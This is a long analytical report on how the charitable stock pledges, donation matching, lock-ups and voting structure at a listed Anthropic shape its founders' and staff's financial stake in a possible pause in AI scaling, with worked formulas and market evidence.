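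The S-1 calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can change their minds. Canelakes adds that the timing, amounts and recipients remain undecided. Since the founders haven't promised anything to a particular charity, it's hard to see which charity could sue them for the money. An undecided amount seems inconsistent with the 80% figure, but a company telling investors about a possible gift of 8% of its stock has good reason to warn them that it might not happen. Founders who fully meant to give would probably have approved the same wording, so it is weak evidence about their intentions.

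The choice of vehicle is also open. Sataua reports that the founders could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or "other philanthropic vehicles". Some billionaires give through a limited liability company (LLC), which can make both grants and for-profit investments. Anthropic chose an LLC for its own Public Benefit Fund so that it could switch between forms of giving. For this report's purposes, shares in a founder's personal LLC would still belong to the founder, who might nevertheless count them towards the 80%.

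### What a revocable promise does to the stake

Until founders transfer their shares, they bear the full loss if the price falls, and they may still keep the money. How much the pledge weakens a founder's stake therefore depends on how likely the founder thinks they are to honor it.

Call that likelihood *q*. For a founder with *N* shares who has pledged 80% of them, the expected stake against a price fall of *d* is

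*dN* × [1 − 0.8*q*(1 − *w*)]

where *w* is still the charity weight. With 1,000 shares, a $30 fall and *w* at one half, the stake rises from $18,000 for a founder who is certain to give to $24,000 for one who thinks the chance is only even. If *w* is one, *q* drops out, because such a founder minds the loss equally whether the money was going to charity or not.

The relevant *q* is the founder's own estimate, which nobody else can observe. A founder who privately expects to give everything may already think of the pledged shares as gone, regardless of what is in the S-1, while one who privately has doubts still has most of a fortune to protect.

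The formula leaves out one way a revocable pledge could weaken the private stake more than a binding one. Suppose a founder has $20 billion of shares and mainly wants to keep $4 billion, which at today's price means giving away 80%. If a pause halved the price, the founder could still keep $4 billion by cutting the gift from $16 billion to $6 billion, and would have no private loss. A binding pledge of 80% would have left the founder with $2 billion. Giving only $6 billion, or 60% of the shares, would break the founder's promise, but "amounts undecided" leaves room for it.

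### How the Giving Pledge has fared

Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), found that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died, or 36%, kept the promise, counting each couple or family as one signer. People who doubt the founders' pledge sometimes cite the 36% as the share of deceased original signers who kept their promise, but only 14 of the 22 were original signers from 2010.

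Twenty-two is a small sample, and some of the report's figures are inconsistent. It counts 8 signers who gave at least half and "the remaining 13" who didn't, for a total of 21. It puts the combined wealth at death of all 22 at $43.4 billion, but that of the 14 original signers among them at $59 billion. Some estates were still unsettled, and gifts through donor-advised funds are often impossible to trace.

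A bigger problem is that the formula counts bequests twice in the denominator. Collins and colleagues divide everything a person gave, including bequests, by the sum of those gifts and the person's wealth at death, which already includes the bequests. Someone who gave nothing while alive, died with $10 billion and left all of it to charity would score 10/(10 + 10), or 50%.

David Rockefeller, the banker, died with $3.3 billion, and his lifetime gifts and bequests came to about $1.7 billion. The formula gives 34%, which fits the report's "roughly a third", but it counts his bequests of about $700 million twice. Counting them once gives 40%, still less than half. For Barron Hilton, the hotel heir, the formula would give 44%, but the report lists him at 77% and includes him among the eight. So the report doesn't seem to have applied its formula consistently, and a corrected count could well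 be higher than eight.

A Giving Pledge spokesperson made a different objection, calling the report "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations (Fortune, 2026). That seems wrong as a criticism of the 36%, since the fulfilment figures include such gifts. The report credits Laura and John Arnold, the only living couple it found to have met the pledge, with giving $4.76 billion, and says most of it went to their own foundation. It criticizes foundations because they can hold money for years before it reaches a working charity. The institute wants higher taxes on great wealth, so it has little reason to judge billionaires generously, but most of the problems above are visible in its own numbers.

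The average share given away is more informative than the 36%. By the report's estimate, the deceased signers gave away an average of 43% of their wealth, though they had promised at least 50%. That average includes Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune. If Anthropic's founders also gave away 43% of their shares, a founder with 1,000 shares would personally bear $17,100 of a $30,000 loss, compared with $6,000 if they gave the full 80%.

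Living signers have been much slower to give. The 32 original American signers who were still billionaires had given away an average of 17.8%, and 29 of the 32 were richer than in 2010. They haven't broken their promise, because they can still leave the money in their wills. But a promise to give eventually does little to weaken someone's stake now. Fifteen years after signing, most of these people still held most of their wealth personally, and they would have been the first to lose money if the markets fell.

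A donor can also meet a percentage pledge more easily by shrinking the wealth it applies to. Albert Ueltschi, who founded a pilot-training business, moved about half his assets into trusts for his heirs before he died, and most of Rockefeller's estate was in trusts for his children. The words "personal equity" would allow a founder to do something similar, though there is no sign that any founder has.

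It's hard to say how well the Giving Pledge's record predicts what the Anthropic founders will do. They may be more likely to keep their promise, because they made it before they were rich and each made it alongside six colleagues who would notice if they broke it. Nearly everything they own is also a single listed stock, which is easy to give away once the lock-up ends. But they promised 80% rather than half, and their pledge has no deadline, whereas the Giving Pledge must be met by death. The record is a reason to put *q* noticeably below one, but it's too thin and too badly measured to support a specific number.

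### Proposals to make the pledges binding

Some people interested in effective giving have proposed asking or pressing the founders to make their pledges legally binding. This is possible, since Drake Thomas and other Anthropic employees have made binding pledges. The proposals would affect a founder's stake in different ways.

The easiest option is a will that leaves the pledged shares to charity. It would guard against a founder dying before giving them away, which matters because many Giving Pledge signers left their giving to their estates. But a founder can rewrite a will at any time, so it would hardly change what they stand to lose from a pause next year.

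A contract to hand over the shares would weaken a founder's stake more than a pledge does. The founder would know that 80% of any loss belonged to the charities, and *q* would be close to one. But the contract would have to promise shares rather than a dollar amount. A founder with $20 billion of stock who promised a fixed $16 billion would be ruined if the price halved, because the stock would then be worth only $10 billion. That promise would give the founder a stronger reason to oppose a pause.

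Founders could also transfer the shares to a donor-advised fund as soon as their lock-up allows. They might reasonably object that they don't yet know which charities could use such sums well, or that, like Thomas, they may come to prefer political donations. The fund would let them choose charities later, but they couldn't use it for political donations. A founder who wants to keep that option has a sincere reason for a revocable pledge, and outsiders couldn't easily tell that founder from one who wants to keep the money.

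None of these steps would affect the charitable part of the stake, so binding the pledges mostly helps with founders who don't care very much about the causes. Those founders are presumably the least likely to sign, though it would still be useful to know who refused.

### Giving away 98% and keeping a vote

The pledge covers the founders' shares but not their control of the company. They hold 50.1% of general stockholder votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to the Founder LLC, a company the seven own. These votes help elect some of the directors, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the majority. Class A stockholders, including the public and the founders, share the other 49.9%. Issuing more stock can't dilute the 50.1%.

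Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the LLC's members decide by majority, so any four of the seven control the share. (Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.) If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days.

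To remain members, founders must keep 2% of the shares they held at listing, an average of about 4.8 million each. If they honoured the pledge in full, they would have ten times as many left. The rule depends only on the number of shares, so a pause that halved their price wouldn't put anyone's membership at risk.

Founders could therefore come close to the position that Anthropic designed for its trustees. A founder who gave away 98% would have little private wealth depending on the share price, by the standards of the other founders, and would still have one of seven votes in the LLC. A founder who also gave away the last 2% would lose the vote, and if five founders did so, the Class F share itself would lapse. Anthropic treats owning shares as a possible source of bias in trustees but requires founders to own shares in order to vote. There may be a sensible reason for the difference, such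 as making sure that the people with the votes still have some tie to the company.

### Who could order a pause, and who could stop one

The company's executives decide whether to train a model, under the board's supervision, and stockholders don't normally vote on it. Among the founders, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Their say over a pause comes from these jobs at least as much as from the Class F share, and giving away shares wouldn't remove them from those jobs.

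If the founders wanted a pause, outside investors would find it very hard to stop them. According to the S-1, Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors could sell their shares and drive down the price, but that would pressure only people who care about the price. The founders' stake therefore matters more at Anthropic than it would at a company whose stockholders could replace the board.

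If the founders opposed a pause, the main check on them would be the trust. One of its five seats is empty. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority to set strategy or manage the company day to day. The trustees could give advice, but to get a pause against the founders' wishes, they would probably have to choose directors willing to impose one and remove those who weren't.

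That power depends on the trust filling its seats. Just before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with seven seats. Common stockholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors had elected one director. The trust had the other four seats, a majority, but had left one vacant. If its three directors had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei would have won, because the chief executive broke ties.

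Employees other than the co-founders now have their own Class E stock, which Anthropic describes in the S-1 as having no claim on profits and votes only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. Neither description suggests that staff could use Class E to start or block a pause. Employees who donate their ordinary shares shouldn't lose these votes, since Class E is a separate class with no economic value.

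Class E could still matter in a fight over the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, investors held that sort of power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate the trust arrangement. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and staff, nearly all of whom own shares, could together defeat trustees who tried to force a pause. The outcome could then depend partly on how much founders and staff would lose from a pause, both personally and in what they could give away.

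There is little sign of such a fight for now, because the founders aren't proposing to stop. Mowshowitz also concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He says the company argues that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. Amodei gave much the same reason in January for opposing a pause, and it would apply equally to a founder who had already given away 98% of their shares.

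## How staff donations are matched, held and sold

Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges, but its staff give under the written terms of a company programme. Those terms determine how large an employee's giving budget becomes and how long it must stay in Anthropic stock. The holding period matters more for a pause in scaling, because a fall in the share price costs a charitable fund nothing once it has sold its shares.

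### From pledge to grant

An employee who joins the programme first chooses how many shares to pledge. For people who joined Anthropic in 2024 or earlier, the company matches up to half of their shares at 3-to-1, and for later hires, up to a quarter at 1-to-1. Canelakes took the ratios from plan documents filed with the S-1. Early staff seem to have kept the old rate when the company lowered it for newcomers. The founders don't qualify for a match.

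The lower ratio and the lower limit together reduce how much later employees can send to charity with the match. An early employee with 1,000 shares can pledge 500 and send 2,000 to charity, including the match, while a later employee with the same holding can get a match on 250 and send 500.

Most employees can donate their shares only after the shares vest and the lock-up ends. Donated shares typically go to a donor-advised fund. The Associated Press named Daffy as one of the fund providers that Anthropic works with, and reported that the company makes its match in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's S-1, Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but almost no votes. A matching share would therefore lose as much value in a scaling pause as any other share, but the charity holding it has almost no say over the company. If the charity sells the share to an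 unaffiliated buyer, it generally converts to Class A, and the buyer gets Class A voting rights.

The last steps are selling the shares and making grants to working charities. People who follow philanthropy mostly ask how soon the grants will come. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by the Associated Press, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the perils and promise of AI to make these donors give sooner. Adam Nash also expects younger donors to give faster, but he has a commercial interest because he runs Daffy, which sells accounts to donors.

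A donor's financial stake in opposing a pause depends on when the fund sells the donated shares, not on when it makes grants. A fund that sells all its Anthropic shares in June but makes no grants for ten years is no more exposed to the share price after the sale than a fund that gives everything away in June. The delay may still be worse for the charities.

### Leaving before the shares vest

Gifts to a donor-advised fund are final, but at least some staff, like Thomas, are legally bound to give well before they transfer their shares. One rough guess is that in spring 2026, about 99% of the stock that staff meant for these funds had not yet reached them. An employee who is bound but hasn't yet transferred her shares has already given up the private use of them, but can't yet move the money meant for charity into safer investments.

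Staff cannot donate shares they never earn, so resigning before pledged shares vest also reduces what their charities receive. Suppose the engineer from earlier, whose 4,000 shares vest over four years, has pledged half of them at 3-to-1. If she leaves after two years, she forfeits 2,000 shares. She would have kept 1,000 of these and donated the other 1,000, which the company would have matched with 3,000 more. By resigning, she therefore loses 1,000 shares, worth about $121,000 at the 3 December price, and her charities lose 4,000, worth about $484,000.

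Without a pledge, resigning would have cost her $242,000 and the charities nothing. If she values a dollar for charity half as much as a dollar of her own, the pledge raises the cost of leaving to the equivalent of $363,000. This matters because resigning is one of the few ways an ordinary employee can object to a training run. The programme could make a generous employee more reluctant to quit in protest, even if she does not want more money for herself.

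The effect on vested shares depends on whether the company matches donations from people who have left. If it does, resigning puts only the match on unvested shares at risk. If it matches only current staff, an employee who resigns before her shares reach the fund could also lose the match on her vested shares, which would make it very expensive to object in the months before a transfer. She would presumably still own those shares. Transformer reported that Anthropic let former employees sell too when it held a tender offer in early 2026.

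### How much staff have promised

About half of the 5,300 employees take part, which makes about 2,650 donors. TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in pledged stock, at about $95 a share, would average $8.7 million per donor, and the matching shares would raise the average giving budget to nearly $29 million. Most participants probably have much less, since the earliest employees hold the most stock and get the best match.

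The $23 billion in staff pledges and the $53 billion in matching shares are both estimates, but they fit the published terms. If staff had pledged $15 billion at 3-to-1 and $8 billion at 1-to-1, the match would be $45 billion plus $8 billion, or $53 billion. About two thirds of the pledged stock would then belong to people on the old 3-to-1 terms.

The limits on the match also give a rough idea of how much the donors are keeping. If nobody pledged more than the company would match, people who pledged $15 billion under a limit of one half must own at least $30 billion, and those who pledged $8 billion under a limit of one quarter must own at least $32 billion. Together they would keep at least $39 billion. Their giving budgets come to $76 billion, so they would have more charitable than private money at risk. In a pause, the charitable loss would matter more to them than the private loss only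 if their charity weight were above about one half.

Weinberg reported that Anthropic booked more than $660 million in non-cash matching expense from October 2025 to March 2026. None of the founders can use the match, but they help pay for it through their stake of about 9% in the company. At $95 a share, they would bear around $5 billion of the $53 billion.

The $660 million is small beside $53 billion, partly because of the share price. The $380 billion valuation of February 2026 works out at roughly $22 a share, using the company's June share count. At that price, the six months of expense would pay for about 30 million shares, only about 5% of the some 560 million matching shares implied by TechCrunch's estimate. The company may have booked some of the rest earlier, and it may not book more until shares vest or change hands. The expense confirms that the match is real and costly, but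 it is a poor guide to the total.

### Who decides when a fund sells

Because the sponsor legally owns the donated shares, it also decides whether to sell them. US tax law gives the donor only "advisory privileges" over grants and investments, so the donor can't force or block a sale.

In practice, sponsors compete for donors and approve nearly all the grants that donors recommend to eligible charities. They are less accommodating about investments. Many sell donated stock as soon as they can and put the money into ordinary funds, though some let large accounts keep a single stock. The law in most US states also encourages selling, because it requires charities to diversify their investments unless special circumstances make it better not to, and to decide within a reasonable time what to do with donated property. An employee's conviction that Anthropic will keep growing might persuade a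 sponsor to wait, but the sponsor would need its own reason for keeping a whole account in one volatile stock.

Donors can avoid tax on their gains by giving the shares themselves instead of selling them first. Suppose an engineer has $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing, and tax takes a third of any gain. If she sells the shares and donates what is left, the charity gets about $667,000. If she donates the shares, the charity can sell them tax-free and keep the full $1 million. She can also deduct their full value from her taxable income if she has held them for more than a year. She must make the gift before a sale is practically settled, or the tax authorities may treat the gain as hers. Staff who paid income tax on their shares when they vested save less, because they have less untaxed gain.

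The limit on the deduction may affect how many shares a donor keeps. Gifts of appreciated stock to a public charity, including a donor-advised fund, can offset at most 30% of her income each year, and she can carry the unused part forward for five more years. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year and gives $5 million of stock could deduct $120,000 a year, or $720,000 over the six years, and the rest of the deduction would expire. Gains on shares she sells for herself count as income, so she could deduct more by selling some of the shares she was keeping. That would reduce what she personally stands to lose from a pause in scaling.

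Donor-advised funds have no payout deadline, but a private foundation, which Sataua lists among the founders' options, must distribute about 5% of its assets each year. Even this rule would allow a foundation to sell its stock slowly. A foundation with $16 billion in Anthropic shares could meet the requirement for a year with about $800 million of grants and keep the other 95% in shares.

In November Anthropic itself pledged $50 million to support nonprofits in the Bay Area until the end of 2027. The money goes through a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation hosts. Canelakes reported that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other recipients. Because the pledge is in dollars, the amount recipients get should not depend on Anthropic's share price.

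### The tender offer of early 2026

Anthropic staff had their first chance to sell shares in a tender offer that opened in late February 2026, less than two weeks after the company finished raising money at a $380 billion valuation. Transformer reported that the offer was limited to $6 billion of shares. Staff reportedly sold about $5 billion and could each sell at most $10 million before tax.

Donor-advised funds reportedly sold only $250 million. Donors wanted them to sell more, but a cap prevented it, and it's unclear whether Anthropic or a fund provider imposed the cap. These figures come from one informal account that relied partly on private information, so they could be fairly inaccurate. If they are about right, staff sold $20 of stock for themselves for every $1 that their funds sold for charity.

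The cap was tiny compared with what staff had promised. The share counts behind TechCrunch's estimate, about 800 million pledged and matching shares, would have been worth $18 billion at the February valuation. The funds sold 1.4% of that. (Staff may have pledged more since, in which case the true fraction was higher.)

An early employee with a million shares who pledged half of them at a 3-to-1 match would have had about $11 million of shares left for herself, and could have sold $10 million of them in the tender. She would then hold about 54,000 shares, while her charities could expect two million, less the small number their fund had managed to sell. Even if she valued a charitable dollar at only a tenth of her own, the charitable shares would account for nearly four fifths of her remaining financial reason to oppose a pause. The rules let her protect her family from a fall in the share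 price much more than she could protect her causes.

Staff seemed generally reluctant to sell that spring, but donors reached their cap, which suggests that some tried to move more charitable money out of the stock than the rules allowed. They may have wanted to make grants at once, or worried about having so much of the money for their causes in one company. Either way, their exposure to the share price after the tender was partly involuntary.

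OpenAI's staff faced a different obstacle when the company delayed a round in which they could donate shares. Employees of a private company usually need its permission to transfer stock, even to a charity. If the company allows sales but not donations, an employee can sell in a tender offer, pay the tax and give the rest in cash. On the tax assumptions above, the charity gets about two thirds as much, but the value of the gift no longer depends on the company. If she waits for a donation round, the charity might get the full amount, or much less if the share price falls in the meantime. A delay therefore gives donors a tax reason to keep their shares.

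### The calendar after the listing

Most of Anthropic's existing holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, and the founders one of up to 365. Canelakes gives the conditions under which each could end early. Counting from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, the main chances to leave the stock are these:

| Date | Who can sell | Limit or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Current and former staff | Up to $6 billion in all, reportedly $10 million each |
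| Early 2026 | Donor-advised funds | Reportedly $250 million in all |
| November 2026 | Existing holders selling in the listing | 23.6 million shares, about $2 billion at the offer price |
| By 17 May 2027 | Most holders, including staff | Possibly sooner, after first-quarter results |
| Around mid-May 2027 | Founders | A portion of their shares |
| By 18 November 2027 | Founders | The rest, possibly sooner, after third-quarter results |

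Some gifts can happen before then. According to the Associated Press, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. A founder who sold shares in the listing would have the cash for such a gift.

The date of a pause matters a great deal for the pledged shares, though. If a pause cuts the price by 40% in March 2027, the early employee with 100 shares at $100 who pledges half at 3-to-1 loses $2,000, and her charities lose $8,000. If her shares and the match instead reach her fund in May, and the fund sells them all at $100 before the same fall in September, she still loses $2,000 on the shares she kept, but the charities lose nothing. Her stake is then half of what it would have been without a pledge, whatever her charity weight.

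In general, someone who pledges a fraction *p* of her shares has a stake of (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 + *m*)*w* until the fund sells and 1 − *p* afterwards, so the match *m* and the charity weight *w* affect her stake only until the sale. Both sides of the argument about pledges could therefore be right about the same person at different times in the same year. If the fund sells in June, she might have more reason to oppose a pause in March than a colleague who pledged nothing, and less reason by September.

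This also means that a lock-up gives donors a reason to want a pause delayed, though not to oppose one altogether. An engineer who thinks the company should stop training could tell herself that the case for stopping will be just as good in June, after the lock-up ends. If the danger is a model due for release in April, a pause in June would be too late to prevent the release.

Even after a fund sells an employee's donated shares, her giving becomes exposed to Anthropic's share price again as long as she works there, because more of her shares vest and her pledge covers part of each new batch. The fund can't sell shares she hasn't earned. A recent hire may have nearly all of her giving budget in unvested shares, so the end of the lock-up does little to reduce her exposure at first.

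### What can still keep a fund in the stock

Even after May, donors who get early warning of a pause can't count on being able to sell. US law forbids people to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. If an engineer learns that Anthropic's leaders are seriously discussing a pause, she shouldn't sell her own shares, and she would take a legal risk by urging her fund's sponsor to sell. The US securities regulator has also warned that giving shares away before bad news can break the same rules.

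Insiders can deal with this by adopting a written trading plan while they have no such information and letting it run, whatever they learn later. Directors and officers generally have to wait at least 90 days before the first trade under a plan, and other employees 30. Founders who are directors or officers would have to adopt a plan by about 16 February to sell on 17 May. A donor-advised fund whose sponsor sells all stock on arrival avoids most of the problem, since the donor doesn't choose when the stock is sold.

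The number of shares is another difficulty. Staff have pledged or will draw about 800 million, and the founders' pledges cover roughly 1.35 billion more. Together, these are nearly twice the 1.127 billion shares that investors bought in the offering. The funds might limit their sales to a tenth of daily trading to avoid pushing down the price. If 100 million Anthropic shares traded each day, selling the staff programme's shares would then take 80 trading days, or about four months, and selling the founders' would take more than six months. The trading volume is illustrative, but donors who start selling in May could easily still hold a good part of the stock in the autumn.

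Some donors will choose to leave the stock in the fund. Anyone who expects the shares to double has a charitable reason to ask the fund to wait, and won't owe tax when it eventually sells. But from then on, the charities depend on the share price by the donor's choice. A donor who complains in 2028 that a pause would ruin her charities could have asked the fund to sell earlier.

Selling the shares also leaves an account with some exposure to AI. If the sponsor moves the money into a broad American index fund, the account will own Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, and probably a little Anthropic. A pause by Anthropic alone would barely affect the account and might help some of its holdings, but a pause by every developer could hurt it noticeably. Short-term government bonds would remove most of that risk as well, but donors who expect rapid growth from AI may not want them.

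### Swapping shares for outside cash

Donors who want to get out of their shares before the lock-up ends have few options. Lock-up agreements usually ban hedges as well as sales, and before the listing Anthropic's contracts reportedly ruled out even loans secured by shares. The equity swap described on Manifold Markets would avoid these restrictions by letting an outside donor take on shares that an employee had given to charity, in exchange for cash the outside donor had already set aside for giving.

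In hindsight, the swap looks bad for Alice. The proposal assumed a company worth $60 billion, and Anthropic listed at 25 times that. Her $100,000 of donated and matching shares would have been worth up to $2.5 million at the offer price, or somewhat less given the new shares issued since. Dave had hoped for $500,000 by 2028. The swap would have let Alice put $100,000 into training safety researchers years earlier, which might have done a lot of good, but few donors who watched the company's value rise will be eager to swap now.

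Shares may be impossible to transfer during a lock-up, but two donors could still trade grants. Dave gives $100,000 today to a charity that Alice chooses, and in May Alice recommends grants that Dave chooses. The effect on Alice's stake depends on how they set the repayment. If she promises him $100,000 of grants, she keeps the whole risk, since a lower share price leaves her less after repaying him. If she promises him grants worth whatever 1,000 of the shares sell for, he bears the loss on those shares if the price falls.

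Either version relies heavily on trust. Once the shares are in Alice's donor-advised fund, they belong to the fund's sponsor, so she can't legally promise the money to anyone. She could also leave the company, lose her unvested shares, or decide that Dave's favourite charity is useless. Dave would be sensible to ask for a discount, and the bigger it is, the more money Alice's causes give up in return for safety.

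Swaps also could not cover much of the programme. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press, while staff giving budgets at Anthropic come to around $76 billion at $95 a share. Charitable donors with spare cash could take over the exposure of a few dozen employees, perhaps a few hundred, and the rest will have to find buyers on the stock market.

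## How much a smaller giving budget costs a donor

Until staff funds find those buyers, a pause could reduce how much their donors can give. The loss could range from a few percent of the money to most of it, depending mainly on who else pauses.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

The 9% fall from a year's delay, at a discount rate of 10%, assumes that the company keeps all its customers. One that stopped alone would probably lose some for good. If the pause lasts *T* years and the company permanently loses a fraction *c* of its future business, the price falls by

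1 − (1 − *c*)/1.1^*T*

The values of *c* below are guesses, but they show how quickly the two kinds of pause diverge:

| Who pauses | Length | Future business lost for good | Fall in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every developer | 1 year | none | 9% |
| Every developer | 5 years | none | 38% |
| Anthropic alone | 3 months | 5% | 7% |
| Anthropic alone | 1 year | 30% | 36% |
| Anthropic alone | 2 years | 60% | 67% |

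The 40% fall in the earlier examples would require either a general pause of a little over five years or a one-year pause by Anthropic alone in which it lost about a third of its future business.

The warning that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's S-1, that it would lose to its rivals without AI to speed up its research, gives some support to the idea that *c* grows quickly. If that is right, a company that stops for a year falls behind by more than a year, because its rivals' models spend that year helping to build better ones. (Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every way they might lose, so a warning in an S-1 is weak evidence of how likely the loss is.)

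Anthropic has also promised to buy computing power, and Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing, so it could afford a short pause. A long one would be much harder, since the bills would keep growing and the revenue might not. Shareholders get only what is left after the bills, so they could lose far more than they would from the delay alone.

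The share price already assumes very fast growth. Investors were disappointed when revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, even though that pace would more than quadruple it in a year. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4%, although traders already knew that it had been through a difficult period. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* reported that the slower growth would probably limit the company's valuation at the listing.

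Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calculated that a $2 trillion valuation, which is near the fully diluted figure for early December, would be about 31 times July's annualized revenue and just over ten times projected 2028 revenue. Revenue would therefore have to triple in about two years. If a pause kept revenue flat for one of those years, 2028 revenue would be about 42% lower, and investors who still paid ten times that revenue would pay 42% less for the shares. Investors who were sure the growth would resume would pay only 9% less, and nobody knows which group would set the price.

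### The September test

Investors had a small test of this idea two months before Anthropic listed. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and other AI leaders quickly backed him. Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) reported that on Monday morning an index of chipmakers' shares fell almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1% to 2%. Nvidia closed 3.3% lower and its rival AMD 4% lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 147 points, or roughly half a percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

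Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said the split exists because chip companies need their customers to keep building data centers. Microsoft or Google, he said, could stop building, keep charging for existing capacity, and end up with more cash.

Anthropic fits neither group well. Like Microsoft, it buys computing power and could save money by buying less, but it has already committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. It also has no older business to fall back on.

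Some later falls were much larger than those in September. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) linked Nvidia's drop on 4 December to reports that OpenAI was missing revenue targets and that Nvidia might file a quarterly report late. Nvidia's shares fell more than twice as much on that news as they had in September after the industry's own leaders called for a slowdown.

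A real slowdown could still be expensive. Luria doubted that one was coming, because no company had announced a halt to training. If the weekend's news raised the chance of a slowdown by ten percentage points, and nothing else moved Nvidia's shares, their 3.3% fall implies that an actual slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by about a third. If the news raised the chance by twenty points, the cut would be about a sixth. These estimates may be too high, because other things also moved shares that day, including oil above $108 a barrel and a 5% yield on ten-year US government bonds.

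### The pause that Amodei wants

In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he later moved some way from that position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. Amodei does not want to halt training. He committed Anthropic to take only one step alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and he wants any limit on speed to cover every frontier company in the democracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

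Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage". But an advantage is relative to competitors, so shareholders in all the companies could still lose if profits arrived later. Dan Ives, another analyst, also doubted that everyone would stop. He pointed out in September that other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, and that China wasn't slowing.

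A slowdown that binds everyone would cost Anthropic's shareholders less than any other kind. Someone who cared only about the share price could easily prefer it for that reason, and so could someone who cared only about safety, because stopping alone might achieve little. Amodei's position is therefore very weak evidence of whether his shares, pledged or not, affect his views.

A pause could protect the share price if it prevented a disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If carrying on had a 5% chance of wiping out the company's value, investors knew this, and a year's general pause removed the danger, the price would fall by about 4% instead of 9%. Investors who had never worried about a disaster would still cut the price by the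 full 9%, and a fund that plans to sell in June would have to accept their price.

### What the last dollar buys

Donors who lose part of a giving budget cut their least promising grants first. Suppose a donor had planned to spend $10 million, starting with the best opportunities she could find. If the share price halves, she can still make the better $5 million of grants, so she loses less than half of the good she expected to do.

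For example, as more money became available, GiveWell lowered the bar for its grants from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. Losing a dollar that would have funded a grant at the bar now sacrifices a quarter less good than it used to.

The logarithmic model of private wealth also works for a cause's budget. If a cause that spends *B* does good in proportion to log *B*, then halving its budget does the same damage whether it started with $10 million or $10 billion. The larger cause loses a thousand times as many dollars, but each does a thousandth as much good. If value were linear, so that every dollar did equal good, the larger loss would be a thousand times worse. The value of giving to global health is probably close to linear for a donor giving a few million dollars, because one more shipment of malaria nets does about as much good as the last, but it can't stay linear for tens of billions.

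*B* has to include all the money the cause receives, whoever gives it. Suppose an engineer gives $10 million to a cause with a total budget of $10 billion. If she alone loses half her money, the budget falls by only 0.05%. If every donor to the cause holds Anthropic stock and the price halves, the budget falls by 50%, which is about 1,400 times worse on the logarithmic model. The engineer loses $5 million in both cases, but in the second nobody else can make the grants she has to cancel.

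Few causes would depend so completely on one company. If Anthropic shares supplied 10% of a cause's money, halving the share price would cut its budget by 5%. If they supplied 70%, the budget would fall by 35%, which is more than eight times as bad on the same model. Global health is probably nearer the first case, because governments and older foundations also fund it. Independent AI safety research could be much closer to the second.

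### How much new money might arrive

The pledges at Anthropic, including the match, were worth roughly $260 billion in early December. If the share price stayed the same and donors spent this evenly over ten years, they would give $26 billion a year. By one rough count, people in effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, give about $900 million a year.

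Most of the $26 billion will probably go elsewhere, and the founders may give late or not at all. But even a tenth of it would raise the movement's yearly total by $2.6 billion, to $3.5 billion. Under the logarithmic model, another dollar would then do about a quarter as much good as it does today.

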